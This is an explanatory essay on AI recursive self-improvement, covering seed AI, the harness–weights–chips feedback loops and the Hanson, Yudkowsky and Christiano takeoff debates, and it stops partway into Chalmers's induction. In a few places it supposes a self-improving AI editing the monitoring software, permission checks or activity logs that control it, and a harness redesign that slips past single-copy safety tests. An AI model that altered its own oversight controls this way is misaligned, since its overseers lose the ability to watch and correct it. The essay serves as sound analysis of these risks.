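# Small steps or radical redesigns in AI self-improvement, and what each means for safety

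## Seed AI and what counts as a small or large step

A seed AI is an AI designed to gain most of its ability by improving its own design, so that each version is better than the last at producing the next. Nobody has yet built a full seed AI. The idea dates from the 1960s and the name from the early 2000s, and people who work on AI safety use both when they ask what would happen if machines took over AI research. They have long disagreed about whether such a system would advance through many small adjustments or through a few redesigns that each discard the old structure. The route affects how well people could predict the system, check it and keep control of it. A related dispute is whether systems that start from different designs would all end up with the same one.

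Part of the disagreement arises because a "large step" can mean a large change to the design, a large jump in ability, a long wait between versions, or a change to the hardware as well as the software. We often can't infer much about one of these from a claim about another.

### From Good's argument to seed AI

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that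 man need ever make".

Good's argument gives a reason to expect a better machine to come next, but not to expect that it will be much better, very different in design, or quick to arrive. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument even leaves implicit the repetition, in which one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. Good's starting point is also very high, since his machine already outdoes every human at everything before the explosion begins. Other pioneers had pictured lower starting points, several of which Yampolskiy (2015) collects in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that programmers should imitate a child's mind and then educate it. John von Neumann thought that machines that build other machines would produce ever poorer ones below a critical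 level of complexity, and that above it the process could become explosive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, turned this into a plan for building AI. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defined a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Its programmers would first build a complete mind from crude subsystems, then use whatever intelligence it had to help develop it further. He thought a program with no intelligence could not make itself intelligent, and he called recursive self-improvement a consequence of seed AI rather than an easy way to build one.

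Yudkowsky divided any process of improvement into an improver and the material it improves. In human culture, knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, so the material grows faster and faster, but the improver, the human brain, has stayed roughly the same. He called such a process weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, changes to the material feed directly back into the improver's intelligence. A seed AI would be unusual because it would be strongly self-improving, since the material it edits is itself.

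Yudkowsky expected the early steps to be small because a weak AI can understand only small parts of any complicated system, including itself. At first it would have to work on minor components, using simple measures of performance supplied by the programmers. He described a series of stages in which the AI begins as little more than an optimising compiler (a tool that makes a program run faster without changing what the program does), then improves a handful of its own components. Next it takes over a significant share of the work, while the programmers still supply nearly all the creativity. Later it makes the same kinds of improvement as they do, but less well, and then it equals and overtakes them. Since he expected small steps because the AI would be weak, the steps might not stay small once it became strong.

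### Yampolskiy's three levels

Software that changes itself is common, and most of it has nothing to do with an intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy sorts it into three levels.

- **Self-modification** changes the code without improving it. Programmers use it to hide how a program works, and virus writers use it to slip past detection software.
- **Self-improvement** makes the program perform better. Genetic algorithms, for instance, try out many variations of a program's settings and keep the ones that score best. The overall algorithm rarely turns into a fundamentally more capable one, and the gains taper off once the easy finds are gone.
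- **Recursive self-improvement** makes the program better at getting better. Yampolskiy reserves the term for software that could replace its original algorithm with a completely different approach, and do so more than once. In 2015 he knew of no working example.

He illustrates the tapering off with a program that optimises other programs for speed. If someone ran it on its own source code, the first pass might yield a gain of 20 per cent and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes there would be no gain at all. The figures are illustrative, but the example shows that a program can edit itself, and even become a faster editor, and still run out of improvements almost at once.

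Yampolskiy's third level requires recursive self-improvement to replace the whole approach. This makes the steps large by definition, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how large they would be. Yudkowsky's distinction has no such requirement, so a program that adjusts a single number in its own search procedure, and then finds the next adjustment faster as a result, has improved itself recursively by a tiny step. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also traces to Yudkowsky's early work the idea that what matters is whether a change expands the capacity to improve, not just performance on some task. In the rest of the discussion, recursive self-improvement (RSI) means improvement of any size that also makes the system, or its successor, better at making further improvements.

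Other writers draw the line elsewhere. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some people use "RSI" whenever AI helps at all to improve AI, others only when the feedback is strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others only when the process runs without people. They decided to avoid the term in technical work. Ord instead uses it for everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where they do none, including those where the gains soon fizzle out. Because of these different definitions, people who agree on all the facts about a laboratory can disagree about whether RSI has begun there.

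### How present systems work, and where the loop runs

The early theory was about a program that reads and rewrites its own source code. Present chatbots and coding agents are instead built around a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training rather than by hand. A program gives the network enormous amounts of text, compares its predictions of the next word with the actual word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers then train the network further on worked examples and scored tasks. A system's architecture is the overall design of its parts and how they work together. It includes the layout of the network, meaning which calculations the network performs and in what order.

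On its own, a trained model only turns an input into an output. Developers wrap it in a harness, a program that gives the model instructions, tools and some form of memory, runs the model's commands, and feeds the results back in. Much of the ability users see in an "agent" depends on the harness. The source code in the old theory therefore has no single counterpart. A fairly short program specifies the network and its training, while most of the ability lies in the weights, which no engineer can read line by line. "Rewriting itself" could mean editing the harness, which takes effect at once. It could also mean training the existing weights further, or writing new training code and training a new model from scratch, which at the frontier takes months and a great deal of computing power.

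For this reason, the loop now runs mostly through laboratories where people and AI systems build the next model together. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's work changed. Between 2021 and 2023, people wrote the code. From 2023, they used chatbots for short snippets, which they copied into their text editors, and from 2025, coding agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes entire files. Yampolskiy called this kind of arrangement indirect RSI, as opposed to direct RSI, in which the system makes all the modifications itself. He doubted that human programmers with steadily better tools amounted to self-improvement, because the programmers themselves stayed the same. It was easier to doubt this in 2015, when the tools wrote little of the code.

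In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) analyses the whole research system, which includes the models as well as the researchers, computers, testing procedures and organisations that turn a result into a new model. He defines operational closure as the fraction of the potential benefit from a better AI that passes through this system and reaches the successor. Closure differs from autonomy, since a laboratory full of people can have high closure if it checks and adopts AI-written contributions efficiently, and a fully automatic workflow can have low closure if most of its output fails the tests.

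Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, write in *From AGI to ASI* that the automation of AI research "has only just begun". According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic has written that RSI systems do not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

K. Eric Drexler argued for a laboratory-centred picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), before coding agents existed. He observed that the tasks open to automation include those of AI research and development. Automating them one by one would speed up AI progress and could lead to recursive improvement of the technology across many separate systems. He contrasted this with the older vision of self-improvement inside "opaque, unitary agents". He argued that fast progress does not require such agents, and that strongly self-modifying ones become less useful just as they become easier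 to build, because very capable AI services would by then already be available to do the same work.

Drexler's distinction affects what counts as a step. A single self-editing agent could replace its whole mind in one decision. Distributed research may have no single program whose replacement would count as the big event, because the next model combines changes from different groups, such as a new data filter from one and a faster training method from another. AI laboratories in 2026 only partly fit this description. Their research is distributed, but the AI that takes part in it is often one general-purpose model, the direct predecessor of the model it is helping to build. A flaw in that model could enter many parts of the process at once, which would be less likely with a collection of unrelated specialised tools.

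### Step size, gain, generation time and loop radius

A cycle is one pass of the loop, in which a person or a system proposes a change, tests it, and keeps or drops it. Four quantities describe a cycle.

**Step size** is how much of the design the cycle changes. A cycle that replaces the architecture instead of adjusting it is a radical redesign. Counting changed lines of code is a poor measure, because a thousand-line edit that leaves the algorithm alone may alter the design less than a ten-line edit that introduces a new mental process. Yudkowsky's account of programming skill helps to show this. At the lowest level, an AI can transform code without changing the algorithm. At the next, it can recognize that two ways of storing a list serve the same purpose and swap one for the other. Higher up, it can invent new algorithms, and at the top it can invent a new mental process and fit it into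 the whole system.

Step size also depends on what counts as one cycle. A laboratory makes many separate changes to its training code between one released model and the next. Each change is a small step, but if the cycle runs from release to release, together they count as one large step. People who argue about whether progress is gradual or sudden sometimes disagree only about which cycle they mean. Ord notes that some feedback loops have no clearly separate generations.

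**Gain** is how much more capable the system is after one cycle. To measure it, Burtsev fixes a set of tasks, a tolerated error and the prices of resources, then finds the lowest cost at which the old and the new system can complete each task. The gain is the weighted sum, across tasks, of the natural logarithm of the old cost divided by the new cost. If the weights sum to one, a system that halves every cost has gained ln 2, or about 0.69. The choice of weights matters. An update that halves the cost of programming and doubles the cost of translation has zero gain if the two count equally, and a positive gain if programming counts for more. Yampolskiy had raised the same difficulty, noting that an improvement to general-purpose software in one area may come with a loss in another, so it's hard to say whether the new version is better at all. Burtsev treats his measure as local, not as a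 universal scale of intelligence.

Burtsev uses a separate term, "recursive gain", for how strongly a rise in research ability increases the productivity of later research. Gain in the earlier sense does not measure this, because a model may become far better at writing poetry without getting better at AI research.

**Generation time** is how long one cycle takes. Ord borrowed the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and he argues that it strongly affects how explosive the growth can become. People often quote a doubling time instead, which combines generation time with the size of the improvement per cycle. A loop that takes one second and doubles the system's ability has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two seconds and quadruples it. An overseer who wants to inspect every version has twice as long to do so in the slower loop, but faces a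 larger jump each time.

**Loop radius** is which parts of the AI and its surroundings the loop can change. The term has no settled definition in the literature, and this is a working one. (Burtsev's "spectral radius" is a property of a matrix and has nothing to do with it.)

A large step may make existing tests and safeguards ineffective, because engineers designed them for the old structure. A large gain may give the system abilities that no one has evaluated. Short generation times leave reviewers little time to check each version before the next one. If the radius is large enough, the loop can also alter the monitoring software or the safety training.

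### A series of widening loops

The radius is easiest to picture as a set of rings around a model. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) groups the possibilities into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and methods for getting more out of a finished model. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, doing the research that firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML do now. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, including mining the raw materials and constructing the factories. Ord's list of examples divides the software loop more finely, from the harness to the first stage of training. The table combines the two. Its delays follow Forethought's estimates, except in the first row.

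| What the loop can change | Example of a change | Delay before it takes effect | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | New instructions, tools or memory around a fixed model | Very short, since no training is needed | Software |
| Weights | Further training of an existing model | Days to months | Software |
| Training code | A more efficient way to train the next model | About three months for a leading model | Software |
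| Architecture | A different network layout | About three months, since it needs a new model | Software |
| Chip design | A better chip from existing factories | Many months | Chip technology |
| Chip production | New factories and more chips | Years | Chip production |

Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in the same order, with software first. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data needed to automate them. Chip research relies more on specialists who pass on their knowledge in person, and its experiments are physical. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

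The wide loops are the slowest, but Forethought's estimates suggest they are more likely to keep speeding up after full automation. In March 2025 it put the chance of sustained acceleration at about 50 per cent for software alone, 65 per cent for chip technology alone and 80 per cent for chip production alone, and called these numbers very rough. The estimate for production is highest because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, while doubling research effort may not double progress. The estimates leave out human bottlenecks such as regulation.

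The rings need not open in order. A company could let an AI propose changes to chip circuits but forbid it to change its own harness. Listing what the AI can change is therefore more useful for safety than saying how far out it can reach. Even if an AI is allowed to edit only its harness, it may be able to edit the controls on itself, because developers often put permission checks and activity logs there.

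### Four cases in which the quantities come apart

A small edit can produce a large gain. Suppose a harness cuts off every error message after the first line, and a coding agent inside it keeps failing because the cause of each failure appears further down. The agent finds the limit and raises it. This changes one number in one file, and the agent now completes twice as many tasks. The example is invented, but the mechanism is fairly ordinary. When one fault holds back a whole system, you can infer almost nothing about the size of the improvement from the size of the repair.

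A program can fully rewrite its code without becoming more capable. At Yampolskiy's lowest level, for example, some computer viruses rewrite their own code to evade detection software but keep the same underlying algorithm. A line-by-line comparison of two copies would suggest a huge step, even though the design has not changed. A stricter case would be a laboratory that spends months on a truly new architecture and finds that it performs exactly as well as the old one. This radical redesign would bring no gain in performance, but it might still matter for safety if the tools engineers had used to inspect the old design no longer worked on the new one.

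A wide loop can take small steps. Genewein and colleagues mention, among recent achievements of AI, faster methods for multiplying matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly, and improvements to the circuits of chips in production. An AI that improves a chip circuit helps improve the hardware on which later AI systems may run, so the radius is large. But the step is small, because optimising a circuit is far from inventing a new kind of computer, and the rest of the chip can stay as it was.

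A narrow self-improvement loop, one that may change only part of the system, can still take a large step. Imagine an AI that may change only its harness. In the existing harness, a single copy of the model works through a task from start to finish. The AI replaces it with one in which dozens of copies divide up the work, criticise each other's results and share a permanent memory. The weights are the same, but the overall design of the system is new, and so are some of the ways it can fail. A safety test that questioned one copy of the model at a time would give the same results as before and would miss whatever the copies do together.

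## The argument over rare breakthroughs and many small gains

In September 1998, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how a seed AI would grow on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in far-reaching future technology. The list was discussing the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's idea of a technological singularity. Hanson expected a seed AI to improve roughly as economies do, by accumulating many small gains, while Yudkowsky expected it to get stuck, leap ahead and get stuck again. Both sides have since refined their positions and conceded some points, but much of the disagreement remains.

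### The exchange of September 1998

Hanson argued from the long history of people improving themselves through knowledge, tools and social organisation. He drew three lessons from it, which Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in full in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*. The first is that people try the easy, valuable improvements first. A smarter creature can make any given improvement more easily, but the improvements that remain are harder. The second is that growth is social, since a whole economy improves together and no single creature improves alone. The third is that easy big wins are very rare, so growth comes mainly from many small improvements. Hanson asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of easy big wins in its own design.

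Either premise could be true without the other. An economy could grow through the work of many people and still get most of its growth from a few inventions, and a lone program could improve itself through thousands of tiny edits. Someone can therefore reject Hanson's view of where improvement happens but keep his view of how large the improvements are.

Yudkowsky denied that history was the right guide. Natural selection shapes people, whereas a seed AI optimises itself, and he thought this difference made analogies with evolution or economies misleading. He forecast a series of "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow improvement only when people intervened or added computing power. He reasoned that the system would race ahead if each increment of intelligence brought enough extra efficiency to sustain the next, and would otherwise stall.

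He also thought that long-run history supported his view. Species stay stable for ages and then change quickly, a pattern biologists call punctuated equilibrium, and he counted the rise of the Cro-Magnons as one such leap. He described the history of AI as a few big wins among many useless failures. His examples included neural networks and EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could apply its rules of thumb to improve those same rules.

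Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, replied that this was also an analogy, based on Yudkowsky's impression of AI research. He argued that if half a dozen big insights explained most of the progress in AI, someone could fit them on a single short page, and a reader who grasped it could program AI about as well as the experts. That plainly isn't so, and Hanson concluded that skill depends on many small insights that take years to accumulate. He added that Lenat himself had concluded from EURISKO that researchers had already found most of the big wins. Lenat had gone on to Cyc, a project to collect huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge.

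That evening Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, answered that the insight of general relativity fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. He then summed up the insight behind each of five AI systems in one line. The insight behind neural networks was to capture a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He thought Lenat had drawn the wrong lesson from EURISKO, since Cyc had failed to reach its major goals. He also cited a new result by the biologist Orr on the sizes of mutations.

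The reply weakens the test, because Hanson's page would measure how hard it is to become an expert, not which insights produced the progress. A field's latest advance could come from one idea that still takes ten years of training to use. But Yudkowsky also made a concession when he described science as a structure of many small insights, some medium ones and a few large ones. If a large insight only works inside such a structure, a seed AI that found one would still need the small ones around it.

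Hanson also argued that cultures are just as "self-enhancing" as a seed AI, because they choose what to teach the young. Yudkowsky answered that smarter people had produced more culture and larger populations, but that intelligence had not fed back into intelligence. He later described this as the difference between weak and strong self-improvement. Hanson also objected that the sharp changes in human history were changes in growth rates. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. A breakthrough of this kind would speed up later progress without a sudden jump in ability, and an observer might not notice it until later.

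In a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), another member of the list, John Clark, asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but found them astronomically faster. Hanson said he would first have to hear why the rate should rise so much. He did not say small insights must come slowly, and his third premise does not imply it.

### The "AI big wins" thread

Later that month Hanson offered a simple model. The AI has a list of ideas for optimising itself and some indication of which are most promising. Each idea either fails completely or brings a 10 per cent improvement. As the AI improves, it can implement and perhaps evaluate ideas faster. But because it tries the most promising ideas first, it must look through more and more of them to find one that works, and each takes more effort to implement.

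Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: AI big wins*, welcomed this argument and accepted it for an AI at one level of intelligence. He expected such an AI to produce a spurt of ideas and then level off, as EURISKO had. For him, the important question was whether the spurt carried the AI to a new level. He compared the AI to a climber whose arms grow longer at each rung of a ladder. If the climber can't reach the next rung after a few tries, more tries are unlikely to help, and the climber stays there until a person gives it a boost.

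He thought human progress is steadier because a society contains many kinds of mind, and a genius eventually turns up to solve each problem that holds the others back. If all physicists had the same brainpower, he argued, none would arrive at Newton's theory of gravity until all of them were as capable as Newton, and they would then stay at that level for centuries, until all of them were as capable as Einstein. He admitted that an AI need not have a single level of intelligence, but thought it came closer to having one than a society does. The laboratories of 2026 fit that description less well, because people and AI systems with different strengths work together on the next model. People can help whenever the AI gets stuck, which should make progress steadier than he imagined.

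Hanson (1998), in *Re: AI big wins*, pointed out that the same reasoning applies to radical redesigns. A programmer's ideas for changing the fundamental architecture also vary in chance of success, value and effort, and the programmer tries the best ones first. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Fwd: AI big wins*, explained that he had meant the levels the AI pushes itself through. Each jump in intelligence should let the AI come up with a new list of ideas, and if it can't, it has reached a bottleneck. He conceded that the lists themselves "probably behave like you said they would".

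Both men now accepted that a thinker of fixed ability runs short of good ideas, whether small adjustments or new architectures. They still disagreed about whether an improved thinker would find new ideas good enough to improve it again, and neither had data on that.

Hanson also tried to write the theory down as equations. An AI has computing power *P*, optimisation *O* (the speed and size of its code) and intelligence *I*. It divides its effort among the three in fractions *a*, *b* and *c*, so *P*, *O* and *I* grow at the rates *aA*(*P*,*O*,*I*), *bB*(*P*,*O*,*I*) and *cC*(*P*,*O*,*I*), where the functions *A*, *B* and *C* give the progress that full effort would bring. In another forwarded message, Yudkowsky (1998) agreed that this was his view. He usually took *A* to be zero, because he doubted that an early AI could do research on chips. Holding *P* and *O* constant, he defined the total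 improvement as the sum of a series. The first boost to intelligence is *C*(*P*,*O*,*I*), the second is what *C* gives once the first boost has been added to *I*, and so on. A small sum means the AI has hit a bottleneck, and a large one means there has been a breakthrough.

By this definition, a breakthrough can consist entirely of small steps. If the first boost adds 10 points to some measure of intelligence and each later boost is half as large as the one before, the total gain approaches 20 points. If each boost is instead 90 per cent of the one before, the total approaches 100, although no single boost exceeds 10. Yudkowsky expected a given design either to run through its whole series within a few hours or to stall. If it ran through the series overnight, someone checking the next morning would see what looked like a single large gain.

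Yudkowsky defended his expectation of sharp jumps by claiming that any reasonable equation of the form *y*′ = *f*(*y*), in which ability *y* sets its own rate of growth, gives a curve that is either flat or sharp. This is mathematically wrong. If *y*′ = 1/*y*, progress gets harder as ability grows. Starting from an ability of 1, the first doubling takes 1.5 units of time, the second takes 6 and the third takes 24. Ability keeps growing without limit, but ever more slowly, so the curve is neither flat nor sharp. He had earlier written that he would bet everything he owned against a real AI following his equation.

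His argument about speed was better. He wrote that computers and people work at such different rates that a self-improving AI is unlikely to advance at exactly human speed. This is persuasive for a program that can test a change to itself in seconds, but less so for one that must wait three months for a new model to train, because people can do a good deal in that time.

### From the 2008 debate to the nuclear pile

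The two men returned to the subject in 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI asked to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like an ordinary programming problem, but if the AI's own memory uses X, it can install the new algorithm and start the next problem with a better memory. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A constant investment yields *y* = *mt*, while reinvested returns obey *dy*/*dt* = *my* and grow exponentially, as *y* = *e*^(*mt*). He argued that a whole chain of such feedbacks, once closed on itself, should either peter out or "go FOOM", his expression for a sudden explosion of ability, because a moderate pace would need an improbably exact law of diminishing returns. He also conceded that a young AI left to itself would stall almost at once, so its programmers would have to push it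 along first.

Hanson still focused on the wider world. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger summarize his claim as "the power is in the culture", so superintelligences could not outstrip the rest of humanity. Soares and Bensinger are allies of Yudkowsky, but their summary fits the second premise of 1998. By 2008, the size of each improvement mattered less to the argument than whether one project could leave everyone else behind.

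*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) tries to turn the dispute into a question about returns on investment, namely how much an AI gains when it puts its gains in thinking ability into further improvements. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction made by humans, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. Such a reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, a number called *k*, and dies out if *k* is below one. The team withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time, and after each move the neutron level rose and then flattened. When Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, *k* reached 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down after twenty-eight minutes.

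Growth was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. With *k* at 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said explicitly that he wasn't arguing by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent. But the pile does show that a rare breakthrough doesn't require a radical redesign. The team moved one rod by a foot and left the design alone, and the behaviour of the whole system changed in kind. If a system is already close to a threshold, a small adjustment is enough. We can't learn from the pile whether AI research has such a threshold.

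Yudkowsky then set out three positions.

- **Fizzle (*k* below one).** Effort *w* brings returns of only log(*w*). With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is about 6.908, and reinvesting it raises the return to only 6.915.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above one).** AI speeds up economic growth gradually, because no single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of all progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, and noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.
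- **Explosion (*k* well above one, on short timescales).** This was his own view. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so returns had not been falling steeply. And people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in faster neurons, as an AI could in faster processors.

In 1998 and 2008 Yudkowsky had treated the middle course as nearly impossible, but here he placed it on a spectrum. He also admitted that nobody understood cognitive algorithms well enough to calculate the threshold, as Fermi had for a nuclear chain reaction. He asked each side to write down its return curves so that historical evidence could refute some of them.

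### Christiano's case for continuous progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a new argument for the gradualist view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano (2018), in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, summarised it in two premises: it is easier to build a worse version of something than a good one, and a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an impact. It follows that weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time the most powerful ones arrive. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would involve far faster growth than that of any modern economy.

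Christiano acknowledged that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to the historical pattern. He thought the best argument for a sudden change was the gap between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains differ much less than their achievements. He replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas developers will optimise even their early systems for usefulness. He also argued that an AI that was good at improving itself would be preceded by a worse one that improved itself more slowly.

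Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as the heir to Hanson's gradualism, but Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, while Christiano was thinking of machine learning. Christiano also put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, and the growth he expected was still explosive in the long run. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates two hypotheses that people often conflate, that very capable AI will emerge suddenly and that its emergence will have an explosive aftermath. Christiano mainly disputed the hypothesis of sudden emergence.

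### The 2021 dialogues

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on *Takeoff Speeds*, and he and Christiano then argued about it directly. Yudkowsky mainly disputed the premise that a slightly worse system has nearly the same impact. He argued that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the effect. His example was chimpanzees, which have at least 95 per cent of the human "brain tech" but don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also cited AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, which he said contained very little innovation over earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in Go performance. If he was right about AlphaGo, it was a small step that produced a large gain.

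He also rejected the idea that an AI mediocre at self-improvement would give warning of one that was great at it. He wrote that there is a huge gap in behaviour between "a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and 1.001". The arithmetic supports him if there are enough rounds of multiplication. After 100 rounds, a starting quantity of 1 becomes about 0.90 at the lower factor and 1.11 at the higher one. After 10,000 rounds, it has shrunk to about one part in 22,000 at the lower factor and grown about 22,000-fold at the higher one. At one second a round, 10,000 rounds take less than three hours, but at three months a round they take 2,500 years. How much warning the mediocre system gives therefore depends largely on how long each round takes, which the premise of continuity does not specify.

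Christiano answered that AI would at some point make people and AI together twice as productive at AI research, and that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. AI would become the main source of progress when it was about as fast as human researchers, long before it could double its own ability in seconds. If one system could go through an intelligence explosion in a day, he added, a system from years earlier could have done so in a month, so the explosion would have begun with the earlier system. He accepted that this assumes developers use their earlier systems this way, and thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or could not, and then one day became willing.

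Yudkowsky also made some concessions. He said the first path to a very powerful AI might consist of many small innovations, as in chip manufacturing, where small improvements add up to perhaps 10 per cent a year. He still expected that path to end in "weird, discontinuous, and fatal behaviors". He also thought progress from 2015 to 2020 had been sharper than he had predicted, and called this his own error. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's views had done badly over the same years.

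Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet that would settle the matter but didn't agree on one. Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor, improve slightly at a time, and greatly speed up coding well before any catastrophe. Anthropic later described a progression in its own laboratory that fits this expectation, from short snippets to agents that write whole files. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he said during the conversation that he wouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two.

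### A smooth field and a jump inside one project

Yudkowsky brought up an AI system that starts working only after someone tells its developers about a particular training technique. Christiano agreed that this would happen "all the time for individual AI projects but not for sota", meaning the state of the art. He said the leading projects have already made the easy improvements.

So by Christiano's own account, smooth progress for the field doesn't rule out a jump inside one project. Suppose the best score in the field rises from 60 to 62 to 64 over two years, while a weaker laboratory fixes a basic fault in the second year and goes from 20 to 63. The field's best score still rises smoothly because the weaker laboratory never takes the lead. But the people who check that laboratory's system now have to assess one whose score has more than tripled, and the field's smooth progress hasn't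 made their job easier.

Christiano needed further arguments against a jump by the leader. When he, Ngo and colleagues continued the discussion later that month, he relied on two claims about technology. Making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and more people are already working where the returns are larger. The Wright brothers could surprise everyone because their first aeroplane was worth little money and few people were competing with them. Yudkowsky replied that these claims weren't enough, and that Christiano also had to assume that powerful AI would cost about $100 billion, that several groups would spend $10 billion first, and that this spending would already bring large benefits, with no big thresholds in between.

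Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about how much the history of other technologies should count. Shah started from how rarely inventions have an immediate large impact. He put the chance at around 5 per cent and would raise it only if something about AI set it apart. Bensinger compared this to walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. He thought the base rate for telescopes and steam engines hardly mattered, because general intelligence had already taken over the world once, in humans. Shah didn't see why a human brain should be a different kind of thing from a neural network. Their underlying disagreement was about the nature of intelligence, and more examples from the history of engineering would probably not have settled it.

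AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, agrees with Shah on the base rate. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. If a score normally rises by 2 points a year and one advance adds 20, that is a ten-year discontinuity. This measures the size of the gain, not the size of the step that produced it. No argument convinced the researchers that a large discontinuity is more likely for AI than the extremely low rate for all technologies suggests, but they consider the question open.

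Christiano's case against a jump at the frontier also depends on how fast research spending grows and how many competitors there are. He said in 2021 that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, because the leaders would have less time to exhaust the easy gains. The recent Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement* concludes that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff. It also describes an industry in which two or perhaps three laboratories are pulling away from the rest. With so few at the front, the field's progress is little more than the leader's, and gains at other laboratories would not smooth out a jump.

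### Seed AI after deep learning

By 2022 the leading AI systems were trained rather than written by hand, and critics were asking why Yudkowsky's institute had spent so much time on recursive self-improvement. Soares and Bensinger replied that in 2003 no approach to AI worked well, including deep learning. They said it was reasonable then to guess that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, and that they would then build a system small and clean enough to take over its own improvement.

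They conceded that the institute's staff had been slow to see how far deep learning might go. Soares recalled that in January 2015 he still put the chance of it "going all the way" at 10 to 40 per cent. They also conceded that people might stumble into an AI with drastic abilities before it had done much to improve itself. They still maintained that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly improve far beyond human level, and they presented recursive self-improvement mainly as an argument against people who thought AI could never get that far. One reader objected that this played down the history, since the institute had intended to build a seed AI. Yudkowsky's 2002 plan, which set out stages for handing the work over from the programmers to the program, supports this objection.

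Training undercuts part of the original theory. A trained network has no neatly separated memory algorithm X that it could take out and replace, and retraining is slow, so a leading model could hardly change its weights to make the leap within a few hours that Yudkowsky imagined in 1998. Soares and Bensinger still considered it plausible that the first systems with general reasoning ability could get a big boost from working on their own architecture, but that boost would have to wait for a new model. The fast loop of the original theory remains possible in the harness, where changes need no training.

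## When small gains can add up to explosive growth

A self-improvement loop in the harness would probably advance through small changes that each bring a small gain. Their combined effect depends on how quickly the gains shrink and how long each cycle takes. In several models by philosophers, computer scientists and economists, growth becomes explosive even though no single gain is large. It is much harder to determine whether any real system meets the conditions for such growth.

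### Chalmers's induction

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's argument into an induction, a proof in which each case leads to the next. Suppose people build a system, AI₁, that is more intelligent than they are by some amount δ. Since AI₁ is a better designer than its makers, it can build a better system than they could. This system, AI₂, exceeds AI₁ by at least δ. AI₂ can build AI₃ in the same way, and after enough generations the series reaches superintelligence. Chalmers adds that a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention could stop the series.

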